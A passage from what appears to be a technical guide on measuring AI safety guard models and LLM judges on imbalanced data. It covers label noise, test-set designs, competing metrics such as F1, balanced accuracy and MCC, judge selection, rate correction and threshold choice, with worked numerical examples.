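| Measured recall | 79% | 42% | 89% |
| Measured precision | 14% | 15% | 31% |

If the labelling errors are random, the guard seems to miss more than half of the harmful prompts, because it correctly lets through most of the harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, but precision hardly changes. If the guard and the annotators make the same mistakes, for example by both treating "how do I kill a process" as harmful, recall and precision come out too high. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the errors are random or shared.

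In the running example, where prevalence is 10%, random errors in 1% of the benign labels would lower version 1's measured recall only from 79% to about 73%. The effect on a single category can be much larger. One percent of the 1,800 benign prompts is 18, and the weapons category has only 20 prompts. If all 18 were mislabeled as weapons, version 1's measured accuracy on weapons would drop from 70% to about 39%.

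*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in simulations of radiology data. A perfect diagnostic model was scored against labels that wrongly marked 10% of healthy cases as diseased. When 10% of cases were truly diseased, the model's measured recall was about 53%. When 90% were diseased, those false positives mattered much less, but diseased cases wrongly labeled healthy made the measured results for healthy patients worse.

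Human experts would have the same problem. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that if 1% of cases are positive, an expert who picks the majority's label 90% of the time has an expected precision of 0.08.

Rarity can also make the labels less accurate. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which studies medical images, explains that people answer "negative" more often when positives are rare, and so miss more positives. Annotators who see the same imbalanced material tend to miss the same positives, so a majority vote doesn't reliably correct these errors.

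Some developers avoid mass annotation by running a detector over a large pool and keeping what it flags. The share of mistakes in the resulting dataset then depends on how common real examples were in the pool. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured this in *Prevalence Determines Precision* using financial data, where official calendars show which detected announcements really took place. They ran one detector on three pools. When every candidate was a real announcement, none of the detected events were false. When 82% were real, 9% of the detected events were false, and when about 10% were real, 82% were false. These figures are extreme because the detector had a very high false-alarm rate, about 36%. But a safety team faces the same problem if it checks its detector on a pool full of harmful prompts and then runs it on ordinary traffic.

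### Reading the labels

A random sample of an imbalanced set contains few items from the rare class, so the reader should sample each category separately. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports a check of 100 images in each of 15 harm categories, along with a request and a response for each image. The developers judged 94.3% of the 4,500 pieces correct. A figure for each category would be more useful, since the average could be high even if one category had many errors. In a category as small as self-harm or weapons in the running example, the reader can check every item.

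The category labels need checking as well as the harmful-or-benign ones. Graduate students reviewed the entire dataset for *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of records of AI agents at work. They changed only a few safe-or-unsafe labels but made 165 corrections to the finer labels on 129 unsafe records. Errors in the finer labels don't affect total accuracy, but they can distort per-category results.

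A fair check of the labels covers the items where the model disagrees with the label and a sample of those where it agrees, and whoever rereads them should not see the model's answer. *CourtGuard* (2026) found some convincing label errors by examining disagreements between its own system and the labels, including a response that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes and is labeled "safe". But correcting only the disagreements can only raise the model's score, because items that the model and the label both get wrong stay uncorrected.

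### Three designs for a test set

If the audit shows that evaluators can't answer their question with the existing test set, they have to add items or build a new set. The main test set designs differ in what evaluators can estimate from them.

| Design | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix: a random sample of real traffic | Prevalence, precision and total accuracy in use | Very few items in rare categories |
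| Equal numbers in each class or category | Recall, false-alarm rate and per-category accuracy | No information on prevalence, so none on precision or total accuracy in use |
| Rare categories oversampled, with weights | All of the above | Needs known sampling rates, and a few items can dominate the result |

A natural sample is the obvious choice for estimating how often something goes wrong, but labelling enough messages to find the rare harms is expensive.

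Building a test set with equal numbers of prompts per category takes the most work for the categories that are rarest in a natural sample. The best-known example for harm categories is *SORRY-Bench*, which Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built to test whether models refuse unsafe requests. They first used GPT-4 to sort the prompts of ten earlier datasets into 44 categories. Fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily represented, while self-harm had only about a third as many prompts. Their own set has ten requests in each category, 440 in total. They had to write many of these because the older datasets had too few.

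That evidence is from 2024, but newer datasets can be just as uneven. By the 2026 guard benchmark's own category counts, threats outnumber suicide and self-harm by about a hundred to one. SORRY-Bench has other limits. It has ten requests per category, so one answer changes a category's score by ten points, and it includes no benign requests.

A test set with balanced numbers of safe and unsafe items can still draw unevenly on its sources. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) presents GuardZoo, which relabels nine datasets under one list of 15 categories and balances safe and unsafe items. Its largest source still supplies 9,219 of the 32,460 items and its smallest 632. Safety-Flag, the benchmark used in the example of the two models that changed places, balances both class and source. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further by pairing its unsafe examples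 with generated safe ones on the same topic, which makes it harder for a guard to succeed by recognising topics.

Balanced prompts don't guarantee balanced responses. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators write prompts to cover four harm categories at four levels of severity, but the models still gave mostly safe answers. The paper warns that the set can't be used to estimate prevalence. One automated grader, judging the answers by category, was 96.2% accurate but caught only 32% of the harmful ones. The paper's category figures imply that 146 of the 5,000 judgments should have been "harmful", so a grader that labeled everything "safe" would have been 97.1% accurate.

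Oversampling with weights is meant to combine the benefits of both designs. The evaluator divides real traffic into groups before labelling, samples more heavily from the groups likely to contain harm, and gives each item a weight equal to the number of prompts it represents. Suppose a keyword filter marks 2,000 of 100,000 logged prompts as possibly about self-harm, and annotators label 500 of these and 500 of the other 98,000. Each item from the first group has a weight of 4, and each item from the second has a weight of 196.

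Suppose the annotators find 100 self-harm prompts in the first sample and one in the second. Without weights, the estimated prevalence is 10.1%. With weights, the estimate is 100 × 4 + 1 × 196 = 596 prompts in 100,000, or about 0.6%. If a guard catches 80 of the 100 prompts in the first sample and misses the one in the second, its recall is 79% without weights and 320 / 596 = 54% with them. The weighted recall is the right figure for this traffic, but it would have been 33 points higher, at 87%, if the guard had caught that one prompt.

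*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used this design to check a judge against human labels. The researchers oversampled responses on which two guard models disagreed, so that these made up 40% of the 1,200 in the sample. Before anyone had labelled a response, they decided to use weights, which removed the temptation to pick the more flattering figure. The weighted accuracy was 88.0%, below the 90% they had predicted. For two of the language models in the study, changing the label on the most heavily weighted response would have pushed the result below 75%.

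## Choosing a metric for skewed labels

After checking the test set, an evaluator has to reduce the confusion matrix to one number or a few. The standard measures disagree about the two guard versions in the running example. With fraud, self-harm and weapons pooled as "harmful", their counts are:

| | Hits (TP) | Misses (FN) | False alarms (FP) | Benign let through (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 158 | 42 | 90 | 1,710 |
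| Version 2 | 140 | 60 | 18 | 1,782 |

Version 1 has a recall of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Version 2 has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it misses more harmful content but wrongly flags fewer harmless users.

### How the summary measures work

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 316 / 448 = 0.705 for version 1 and 280 / 358 = 0.782 for version 2. True negatives don't appear in the formula. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.900 whether the ten false alarms are the only benign items in the set or it also correctly lets through another 10,000, even though the share of benign items it flags falls from 100% to about 0.1%. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. In another of their examples, the same table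 of counts gives an F1 of 0.727 for the rare class and 0.984 for the common one, so anyone reporting F1 should name the class it describes.

**Macro F1** gives each class equal weight, but two formulas go by that name. The usual one calculates F1 for each class and takes the plain mean. The other averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the running example they differ by less than 0.004, but Opitz notes that the gap can reach 0.5. Suppose a benchmark has 990 harmful prompts and 10 benign ones, and a guard flags ten of the harmful prompts and nothing else. F1 is 0.02 for each class, so macro F1 is 0.02 by the usual formula. By the other formula it is 0.505, because perfect precision on harmful prompts and perfect recall on benign ones raise both averages to 0.505. Opitz mentions a team in a research competition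 that developed its system without knowing the organisers used the other formula.

**Weighted F1** averages the class scores in proportion to class size, so the largest class again counts most. It can rise when a classifier makes more mistakes. A guard that lets through every prompt in a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts has a weighted F1 of 0.333. Adding 50 benign prompts that it wrongly flags raises the score to 0.343. Opitz found no clear reason to use weighted F1 instead of accuracy.

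**Micro F1** adds up the hits, misses and false alarms of all classes before applying the F1 formula. When each item has exactly one label, the result is total accuracy. Every wrong answer is a false alarm for the class the classifier chose and a miss for the class it should have chosen. With C correct answers and E errors:

Micro F1 = 2C / (2C + E + E) = C / (C + E)

The averaging rule makes a large difference to F1 when there are several classes. In a three-class example from Baygin and colleagues, micro F1 is 0.890 and weighted F1 is 0.888, but macro F1 is only 0.707 because F1 on the smallest class is 0.444. Collot and colleagues, however, use "micro average F1" to mean the ordinary F1 of the positive class.

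**Balanced accuracy** is the mean of the recall of each class. **Youden's J**, named after the statistician William Youden, contains the same information on a different scale:

J = recall − false-alarm rate

Balanced accuracy = (J + 1) / 2

A classifier that guesses at random has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever share of items it flags. For any classifier, neither measure changes with prevalence as long as its accuracy on each class stays the same, but neither shows how many flags are correct.

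**Cohen's kappa** measures how far accuracy exceeds the agreement that chance would produce:

Kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Version 1 flags 12.4% of the prompts, and 10% of all prompts are harmful. If it flagged the same number at random, it would agree with the labels on 0.124 × 0.10 + 0.876 × 0.90 = 80.1% of prompts. Its accuracy of 93.4% therefore gives a kappa of 0.669. Chance agreement is high when one class dominates, so kappa can be low even when observed agreement is high. Baygin and colleagues give two tables that both have 85% observed agreement but have kappas of 0.700 and 0.318.

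**The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)** is the correlation between the true labels and the classifier's answers, with each coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(flagged × not flagged × harmful × benign)

The Matthews correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and stays the same if the class names are swapped. It is undefined for a classifier that gives the same answer to every item.

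| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Changes with prevalence? | Treats the classes alike? | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy, micro F1 | 0.934 | 0.961 | Yes | No, the larger class dominates | Which class the errors fall in |
| F1, harmful class | 0.705 | 0.782 | Yes | No | True negatives |
| Macro F1, mean of class scores | 0.834 | 0.880 | Yes | Equal weight for each class score | How errors split into misses and false alarms |
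| Macro F1, from mean precision and recall | 0.837 | 0.884 | Yes | Equal weight in each average | Whether one class has both good precision and good recall |
| Weighted F1 | 0.937 | 0.959 | Yes | No, the larger class dominates | Most of the performance on rare classes |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.870 | 0.845 | No | Yes | Prevalence, and so precision |
| Youden's J | 0.740 | 0.690 | No | Yes | Prevalence, and so precision |
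| Cohen's kappa | 0.669 | 0.761 | Yes | Same value if the labels swap | No cell of the matrix |
| MCC | 0.674 | 0.767 | Yes | Same value if the labels swap | No cell of the matrix |

Prevalence can have a very large effect on some metrics. Baygin and colleagues took a classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate and lowered the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%. Its F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016, its MCC from 0.704 to 0.074 and its kappa from 0.700 to 0.014, while its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.850.

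### Why the two versions change places

Version 1 wins on balanced accuracy and J, and version 2 wins on everything else in the table. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive a formula that explains the split between J and MCC. If p is the prevalence and b is the share of items the classifier flags:

MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (b(1 − b)))

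Both versions have the same p, 10%. Version 1 flags 12.4% of the prompts, so its square root is 0.91, and version 2 flags 7.9%, so its square root is 1.11. Version 2's MCC is higher than its J because it flags fewer prompts than there are harmful ones. The adjustment is large enough to put version 2 ahead on MCC, although version 1 has the higher J.

The disagreement disappears on a balanced test set. If half of the prompts were harmful and both versions kept their class rates, version 1 would score higher on every measure in the table. As harmful prompts become rarer, version 2 overtakes it on MCC when about 32% of the prompts are harmful, on accuracy at about 31% and on F1 at about 23%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of calculated cases. At a prevalence of 50%, accuracy correlated at 0.99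 or higher with balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC among classifiers at least as good as a trivial rule. Over all prevalences, the measures agreed less closely. The choice of metric therefore matters most on imbalanced data, which is what safety evaluators usually have.

The measures disagree because they give misses different weights relative to false alarms. In accuracy, a miss counts as much as one false alarm. In balanced accuracy, it counts as much as nine, the number of benign prompts per harmful prompt (1,800 to 200). In F1, the number depends on the score itself and equals (2 − F1) / F1, which is between 1.6 and 1.8 for these two versions. Version 2 scores higher whenever a miss counts as fewer than four false alarms, the break-even point from the second section, so it scores higher on accuracy and F1 but lower on balanced accuracy.

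None of these measures shows that accuracy on self-harm fell from 80% to 50%. Balanced accuracy at least falls, but by only 2.5 points, and it doesn't show why. A third version could flag 78 of the 120 fraud prompts and match version 1 on self-harm and weapons. It would then have 140 hits, like version 2, and with 18 false alarms its confusion matrix would be identical to version 2's. Every measure calculated from that matrix would be the same for both, even though version 2 has become much worse at spotting self-harm and the third version hasn't.

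### Choosing a judge to compare models

Collot and colleagues make the case for balanced accuracy with a specific job in mind. An evaluator wants to know which of several models violates a policy more often, and has a judge label their responses. Let x be a model's true violation rate. The judge flags some of the violating responses, in proportion to its recall, and some of the others, in proportion to its false-alarm rate:

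Measured rate = recall × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

Collecting the terms that contain x gives:

Measured rate = false-alarm rate + J × x

When the evaluator subtracts one model's measured rate from another's, the false-alarm rate cancels:

Measured difference = J × true difference

A judge with a J of 0.6 therefore shrinks a true gap of ten points between models to six. A judge with a J of zero shows no gap, and one with a negative J ranks the models in the wrong order.

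The main example is the pair of judges from the first section, tested on a golden set in which 8.3% of the responses are violations.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro F1, but Collot and colleagues consider judge A better because it shrinks the differences between models' violation rates less. If two models had true violation rates of 5% and 10%, judge A would measure 18.05% and 21.1%, a gap of 3.05 points. Judge B would measure 10.45% and 12.9%, a gap of 2.45 points. Neither judge's measurements would show that the second model violates the policy twice as often as the first.

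How reliably a judge tells two models apart also depends on how much the measured rates vary by chance, and a judge with many false alarms adds more of this noise. In a second example from the same paper, the golden set has 20% violations. Judge A has a recall of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, while judge B has a recall of 20% and no false alarms. Balanced accuracy is 0.61 for A and 0.60 for B, so the paper calls A the better judge. But suppose two models have true violation rates of 18% and 22%, and each judge labels 10,000 responses from each model. The average gap between the models' measured rates would be 0.9 points with judge A and 0.8 with judge B. Judge A's gap would be about 2.5 times its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) and judge B's about 2.9 times, so judge B would tell these models apart more reliably despite its lower J.

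MCC ranks the judges correctly in this example, at 0.35 for judge A and 0.41 for judge B, because the standard error of a measured rate is proportional to √(b(1 − b)), which is also the part of the MCC formula that differs between judges with the same J. When judges label the same number of responses from the same models, ranking them by MCC at the models' own violation rate therefore also ranks them by how clearly they would show a small difference between those models. In the 8.3% example, the judges are nearly tied, with an MCC of 0.427 for judge A and 0.423 for judge B. Judge B would be slightly better at comparing models whose violation rates are below about 7%, and judge A at comparing models above that.

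J is still useful. Uncertainty about a judge's error rates distorts the results less when its J is high, and chance variation stops mattering with enough responses. But choosing a judge by J alone ignores sampling noise, which is often the main problem when violations are rare.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had three judges and five models, with the models' true violation rates drawn at random between 1% and 50%. For each metric, they picked the judge with the highest score on a simulated golden set and checked whether that judge also ranked the models best.

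| Metric used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Ranking accuracy here is the share of model pairs that the judge puts in the right order. Accuracy did worse as violations in the golden set became rarer, and its average loss more than doubled from the balanced sets to those with the rarest violations. Balanced accuracy was affected much less. Enlarging the golden set helped every metric up to about 1,000 to 2,000 labels, but made little difference beyond that.

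The simulation included sampling noise, so it is better evidence for balanced accuracy than the formula alone. But it drew each judge's recall and false-alarm rate independently from anywhere between 0 and 1, which means that about half of the judges were worse than random guessing. Avoiding such judges is an easy way for a metric to do well, and few evaluators would consider using one. The simulation also left out MCC and kappa. It gives good reason to avoid choosing judges by F1 or accuracy, but it can't settle whether balanced accuracy beats MCC among judges that are all reasonably good. (The paper is also inconsistent about the sample sizes behind these results, with 200 responses per model and 800 golden labels in the main text and 2,000 of each in the appendix.)

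The paper describes several limits of balanced accuracy. A judge with higher balanced accuracy can still have lower precision or more false alarms, which may matter more for a particular use. When there are many classes, a rare class with few or unreliable labels can have a large effect on the average. For high-stakes uses, someone still needs to look at the separate error rates and read the outputs.

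The formula's most serious limit is that it assumes a judge has the same error rates on every model. LLM judges can favour responses from their own model family, and no choice of metric corrects for that. If judge A's false-alarm rate were 15% on one model and 17% on another, and both models truly violated the policy 8.3% of the time, their measured rates would differ by 1.8 points. An evaluator who trusted the formula would read this as a true difference of 3 points. Evaluators can check for this with a golden set that contains enough responses from each model.

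### Correcting a measured rate

The same equation can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

True rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / J

Suppose judge A flags 20% of a model's responses. With its recall of 0.76 and false-alarm rate of 0.15, the estimated true violation rate is (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.61 = 8.2%, so most of the flagged responses were harmless. If the judge flags 18% of the next version's responses, the estimate is 4.9%. The estimated violation rate has fallen by about 40%, although the flagged rate has fallen by only 10%.

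The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If judge A's false-alarm rate were 13%, the estimate for the first model would be 11.1% instead of 8.2%; at 17%, the estimate would be 5.1%. A golden set with about 900 harmless responses is too small to rule out errors of that size. These errors matter most when violations are rare, because the corrected rate is then a small difference between two larger numbers. The corrected rate can be negative if the judge flags a smaller share of responses than its estimated false-alarm rate. Reporting a negative rate as zero would hide that either chance has played a part or the judge behaves differently on these responses than on the golden set.

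Human labels that contain errors need the same treatment, since an annotator is also a judge with a recall and a false-alarm rate. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, calculated that if labellers got 18% of each class wrong, a class with a true prevalence of 1% would appear more than 18 times as common as it is. Foody urges researchers to correct such figures before publishing them. Simple equations can do this when the quality of the labels is known and their errors are independent of the classifier's. Correcting for shared errors is harder.

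### The dispute over MCC and balanced accuracy

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) argues that accuracy and F1 can be misleadingly high on imbalanced data, while MCC is high only if a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) extend the argument to balanced accuracy. A high MCC requires high recall on both classes and high precision for both positive and negative predictions, whereas high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of these four rates.

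The missing guarantee matters when harm is rare. Chicco and colleagues describe a classifier that finds 100 of 101 positive cases among about 100,000 and raises 5,000 false alarms. Its J is 0.94 and its MCC is 0.136. If a safety team gave each flagged message a quick second check, J would be the better guide, since the classifier narrows 100,000 messages down to 5,100 and misses only one harmful message. If each flag led to a suspended account, 98% of the suspensions would be mistakes, and the low MCC would reflect that problem.

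MCC has wide support. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes it as robust and particularly valuable for imbalanced data. *SoftMCC* (2026) cites recent studies in which MCC often behaved more reliably than accuracy on skewed data, as well as surveys that tie the choice of metric to prevalence and to how the threshold is set.

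Calling MCC "robust" is misleading if it suggests that imbalance doesn't affect the score. *Mind your prevalence!* gives an example in which a model is scored on two subsets, one with a prevalence of 60% and the other with 90%. On the second, its recall is higher (71% instead of 68%) and so is its recall on the negative class (89% instead of 85%), yet its MCC is lower (0.377 instead of 0.520). Chicco and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend J over MCC for comparing classifiers tested on different datasets, for measuring how far a classifier is from random guessing, and for tasks where finding the true cases matters more than making reliable predictions. Many safety evaluations meet at least one of those conditions, so even by these recommendations MCC isn't always the right default.

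Foody objects that a high MCC guarantees four high rates only if the labels are correct. In his simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss reached an apparent MCC of up to 0.65 when 30% of the labels were wrong and the classifier shared those errors. This could happen in safety work if the same language model, or two closely related ones, supplied both the labels and the classifier's answers. This isn't a reason to prefer J, however, because label errors also make J change with prevalence. With 10% of the labels wrong and a prevalence of 10%, Foody's counts for a classifier with a true J of 0.60 give an apparent J of 0.29 if the errors are independent and 0.83 if they are shared.

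*Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) describes balanced accuracy as unsuitable under extreme imbalance because it gives the minority class too much weight. Whether the weight is too much depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On a random sample of messages in which 0.05% show suicidal intent, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 1,999 false alarms. Some teams might accept that ratio, but it comes from the composition of the sample rather than from anyone's judgment that it is right.

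Opitz compared the measures by testing them for five properties:

- A correct answer never lowers the score, and a wrong answer never raises it.
- The score can distinguish between classes, instead of only counting right and wrong answers.
- The score is an average of one score per class.
- The score stays the same when only prevalence changes.
- Random guessing has a known maximum score.

Of the standard measures, only balanced accuracy has all five properties. Macro F1 in its usual form lacks only the fourth, and accuracy has only the first. Kappa and MCC have the second and the fifth. Their lack of the first matters less for a guard model, because with two classes MCC can't violate it, and kappa can violate it only when the classifier is worse than chance. Opitz holds that "the perfect metric doesn't exist" and doesn't conclude that everyone should use balanced accuracy. He advises giving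 the formula, explaining the choice, and reporting complementary measures, such as accuracy alongside balanced accuracy.

Opitz examined 42 papers describing classification contests and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. Almost three quarters gave no reason for choosing it, or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". The choice of metric can change which system wins. In a contest to classify the sentiment of tweets, two systems tied for first place on balanced accuracy, but the fifth-place system had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recall was also far more even across the three classes, ranging from 64% to 70%, compared with 51% to 88% for one of the winners.

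A different view is that the choice should depend on the consequences of errors. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that metrics should be expected to disagree because each penalises errors differently, and that evaluators should choose a metric according to the task, the data and the consequences of each error. The direct way to apply this is to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, then add up each version's weighted errors. Nobody knows the exact number, but an evaluator who can't say whether it is 10 or 50 may still be sure that it is more than four, which is enough to choose version 1.

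Some kinds of harm can also be worse to miss than others, and none of the standard measures accounts for this. If every miss counts as three false alarms, version 2 is better, with a weighted error total of 198 to version 1's 216. If a missed self-harm or weapons prompt counts as six false alarms and a missed fraud prompt as three, version 1 is better, with a total of 270 to version 2's 324. These weights are debatable, but readers can see them and substitute their own, whereas the relative weights that F1 and balanced accuracy give to misses and false alarms are easy to overlook.

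The argument for weighting errors by how serious they are seems the strongest when choosing a guard for a product. It helps less when publishing a benchmark, because readers will weigh errors differently and have different traffic. The most useful results to give them are the confusion matrix, or recall and the false-alarm rate with the number of items in each class, because readers can calculate every measure in this section from either. If a single score is required, balanced accuracy is easier to compare across datasets than MCC or F1, while MCC is more informative about how a classifier performs at the prevalence of a particular dataset.

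### When an item has several labels

So far we have assumed one label per item, but a message can break several policies at once. A threat that includes someone's home address might violate rules on both violence and personal data. The strictest way to score such items is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every label is right.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard describes an internal test of these open-weight models, which classify text according to a written policy they are given. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the golden labels for all of them.

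| Model | Exact match, several policies | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 76.7% |

ToxicChat is a public set of user messages to a chatbot. The two columns use different data and different measures, so the difference between 46.3% and 79.3% isn't evidence that the model is bad at handling several policies. Exact match would produce a low score even for a model that is good at each policy. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would match all ten labels 46.3% of the time. With three policies, the same score would mean 77% on each. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or the results for each one, so readers can't tell which of these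 is closer to the truth.

Exact match is a total, so on imbalanced data a model can score well by always giving the most common answer. If 60% of the items break no policy, a model that never flags anything scores 60%. The majority baseline for exact match is the share of items with the most common combination of labels. An answer with one wrong label out of ten also scores the same as one with all ten wrong, so a model could improve a lot on one policy without changing its score.

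The opposite approach counts each pair of item and policy as a separate decision. This gives credit for partly correct answers but makes the imbalance worse. If there are ten policies and every item breaks exactly one, a model that never flags anything is right on 90% of the pairs, though its exact-match score is zero. Micro F1 over the pairs is more informative than accuracy. The two are no longer equal, as they are when each item gets exactly one label, because a wrong flag on one policy doesn't have to come with a miss on another. The clearest report gives recall and the false-alarm rate for each policy, and adds exact match for products that need every label to be right.

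### Which measure for which purpose

The measures in this table all assume a fixed threshold, so a different threshold could change the result.

| Purpose | Measure to use | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often a classifier is wrong on data like the test set | Total accuracy | Majority baseline |
| Compare classifiers tested on sets with different prevalence | Balanced accuracy or J | Recall and false-alarm rate |
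| Choose a judge for comparing models | J, and MCC at the models' likely violation rate | Error rates on each model's responses |
| Estimate a model's true violation rate | Measured rate, corrected with the formula above | The judge's error rates and their uncertainty |
| Summarise how well a guard finds harm without too many false alarms, on one test set | F1 for the harmful class, or MCC if correct "benign" labels also matter | Prevalence |
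| Choose a guard for a product | Total cost of errors | The assumed costs and prevalence |
| Score items with several labels | Recall and false-alarm rate for each label | Exact match and its baseline |
| Find a loss in one kind of harm | Per-category accuracy | Number of items in each category |

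## Setting a threshold and predicting results in real use

Most guard models and detectors compute a score before they give a label. The score may be the probability that a language model assigns to the word "unsafe", or the output of a small classifier. If the score reaches a threshold, the guard flags the item. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-alarm rate both rise or stay the same, and raising it has the opposite effect. The results so far for versions 1 and 2 come from one threshold each, and the developer could have picked others.

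Suppose the developer runs version 2 at four thresholds, with enough extra prompts to measure very low false-alarm rates. The threshold of 0.5 gives the results from earlier sections. The last two columns apply to a million real requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Total accuracy on the test set | Errors per million real requests | Precision in real use |
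|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85% | 5% | 94.0% | 50,100 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 1% | 96.1% | 10,290 | 6.5% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 1,499 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 0.02% | 91.5% | 1,050 | 43% |
| Never flag | 0% | 0% | 90.0% | 1,000 | Undefined |

Total accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5 on the test set, where 10% of prompts are harmful, but in real use it is highest for a guard that never flags anything. Flagging a prompt raises expected accuracy only if the prompt is more likely to be harmful than benign, and very few prompts meet that condition when harm is rare. At a threshold of 0.9, 150 flags are right and about 200 are wrong, so flagging nothing would raise total accuracy.

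The effect is easy to calculate for a calibrated guard, meaning one for which 90% of the items that score 0.9 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Suppose a guard is calibrated on data that are half harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is harmful. In traffic with 999 benign requests for every harmful one, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of less than 1%. A request would need a score above 0.999 to be more likely harmful than not. (This assumes that the harmful and benign requests in traffic resemble those in the calibration data.)

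Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in medicine in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*. Their classifier was about 75% accurate on 679 lung nodules, roughly half of them malignant. In a screening programme where one nodule in 100 is malignant, it would send almost one person in four for further tests. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but they consider this a poor substitute for correcting the training, because a model trained at the wrong prevalence may learn the wrong associations. However, a company that uses someone else's guard model can often change only the threshold.

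### Precision at real prevalence

Precision in real use follows from recall, the false-alarm rate and prevalence. Out of N requests, prevalence × N are harmful, and the guard catches a share of these equal to its recall. The other (1 − prevalence) × N are benign, and the guard flags a share of these equal to its false-alarm rate. Precision is the number of catches divided by all flags, and N cancels:

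Precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

At one harmful request in 1,000, the two versions of the guard give these results with their original thresholds:

| Per million requests | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 790 | 700 |
| Harmful requests missed | 210 | 300 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 6.5% |
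| Precision on the test set, for comparison | 64% | 89% |

Version 1 raises 63 false alarms for each harmful request it catches, and version 2 raises 14. Better recall would help version 2 little, because its 9,990 false alarms would remain. Even if it caught every harmful request, its precision would be only 9%. It would need a false-alarm rate of 0.07% to reach 50% precision at its current recall.

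A team with limited review time might therefore prefer version 2, despite its lower balanced accuracy. If the team reads 5,000 randomly chosen flagged requests, it will find about 78 harmful ones with version 1 and about 327 with version 2. A team with time to read every flagged request would find 90 more harmful ones with version 1 than with version 2, but it would have to read 40,050 more requests, or 445 for each additional harmful one.

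A sensible team would read the highest-scoring requests first, which is equivalent to raising the threshold until the team has time to read every flagged request. A fair comparison would therefore use the same number of flags or the same false-alarm rate for both versions. At a threshold of 0.3, version 2 has the same 5% false-alarm rate as version 1 but higher recall, 85% against 79%. Its balanced accuracy at that threshold is 0.90, against 0.87 for version 1, so version 1's lead on that measure came from the developer's choice of thresholds.

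Lowering the threshold might not recover the accuracy lost on self-harm, though. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 30 hits on the test set. Version 2 had missed 18 fraud prompts and 12 weapons prompts, so all 30 could come from those two categories and leave accuracy on self-harm at 50%. The developer has to recheck per-category accuracy at each threshold they consider.

Another way to raise low precision is to send flagged requests to a second, more expensive classifier. Among version 1's flags, 1.6% are harmful, about 16 times the share in all traffic, so the second classifier will have higher precision on them than it would on all traffic with the same error rates. If it catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the benign ones, the two stages together catch 711 harmful requests per million and raise 999 false alarms, a precision of 42%. The 2% has to come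 from tests on benign requests that the first classifier flagged, because these are harder to tell apart from harmful requests than ordinary benign ones are.

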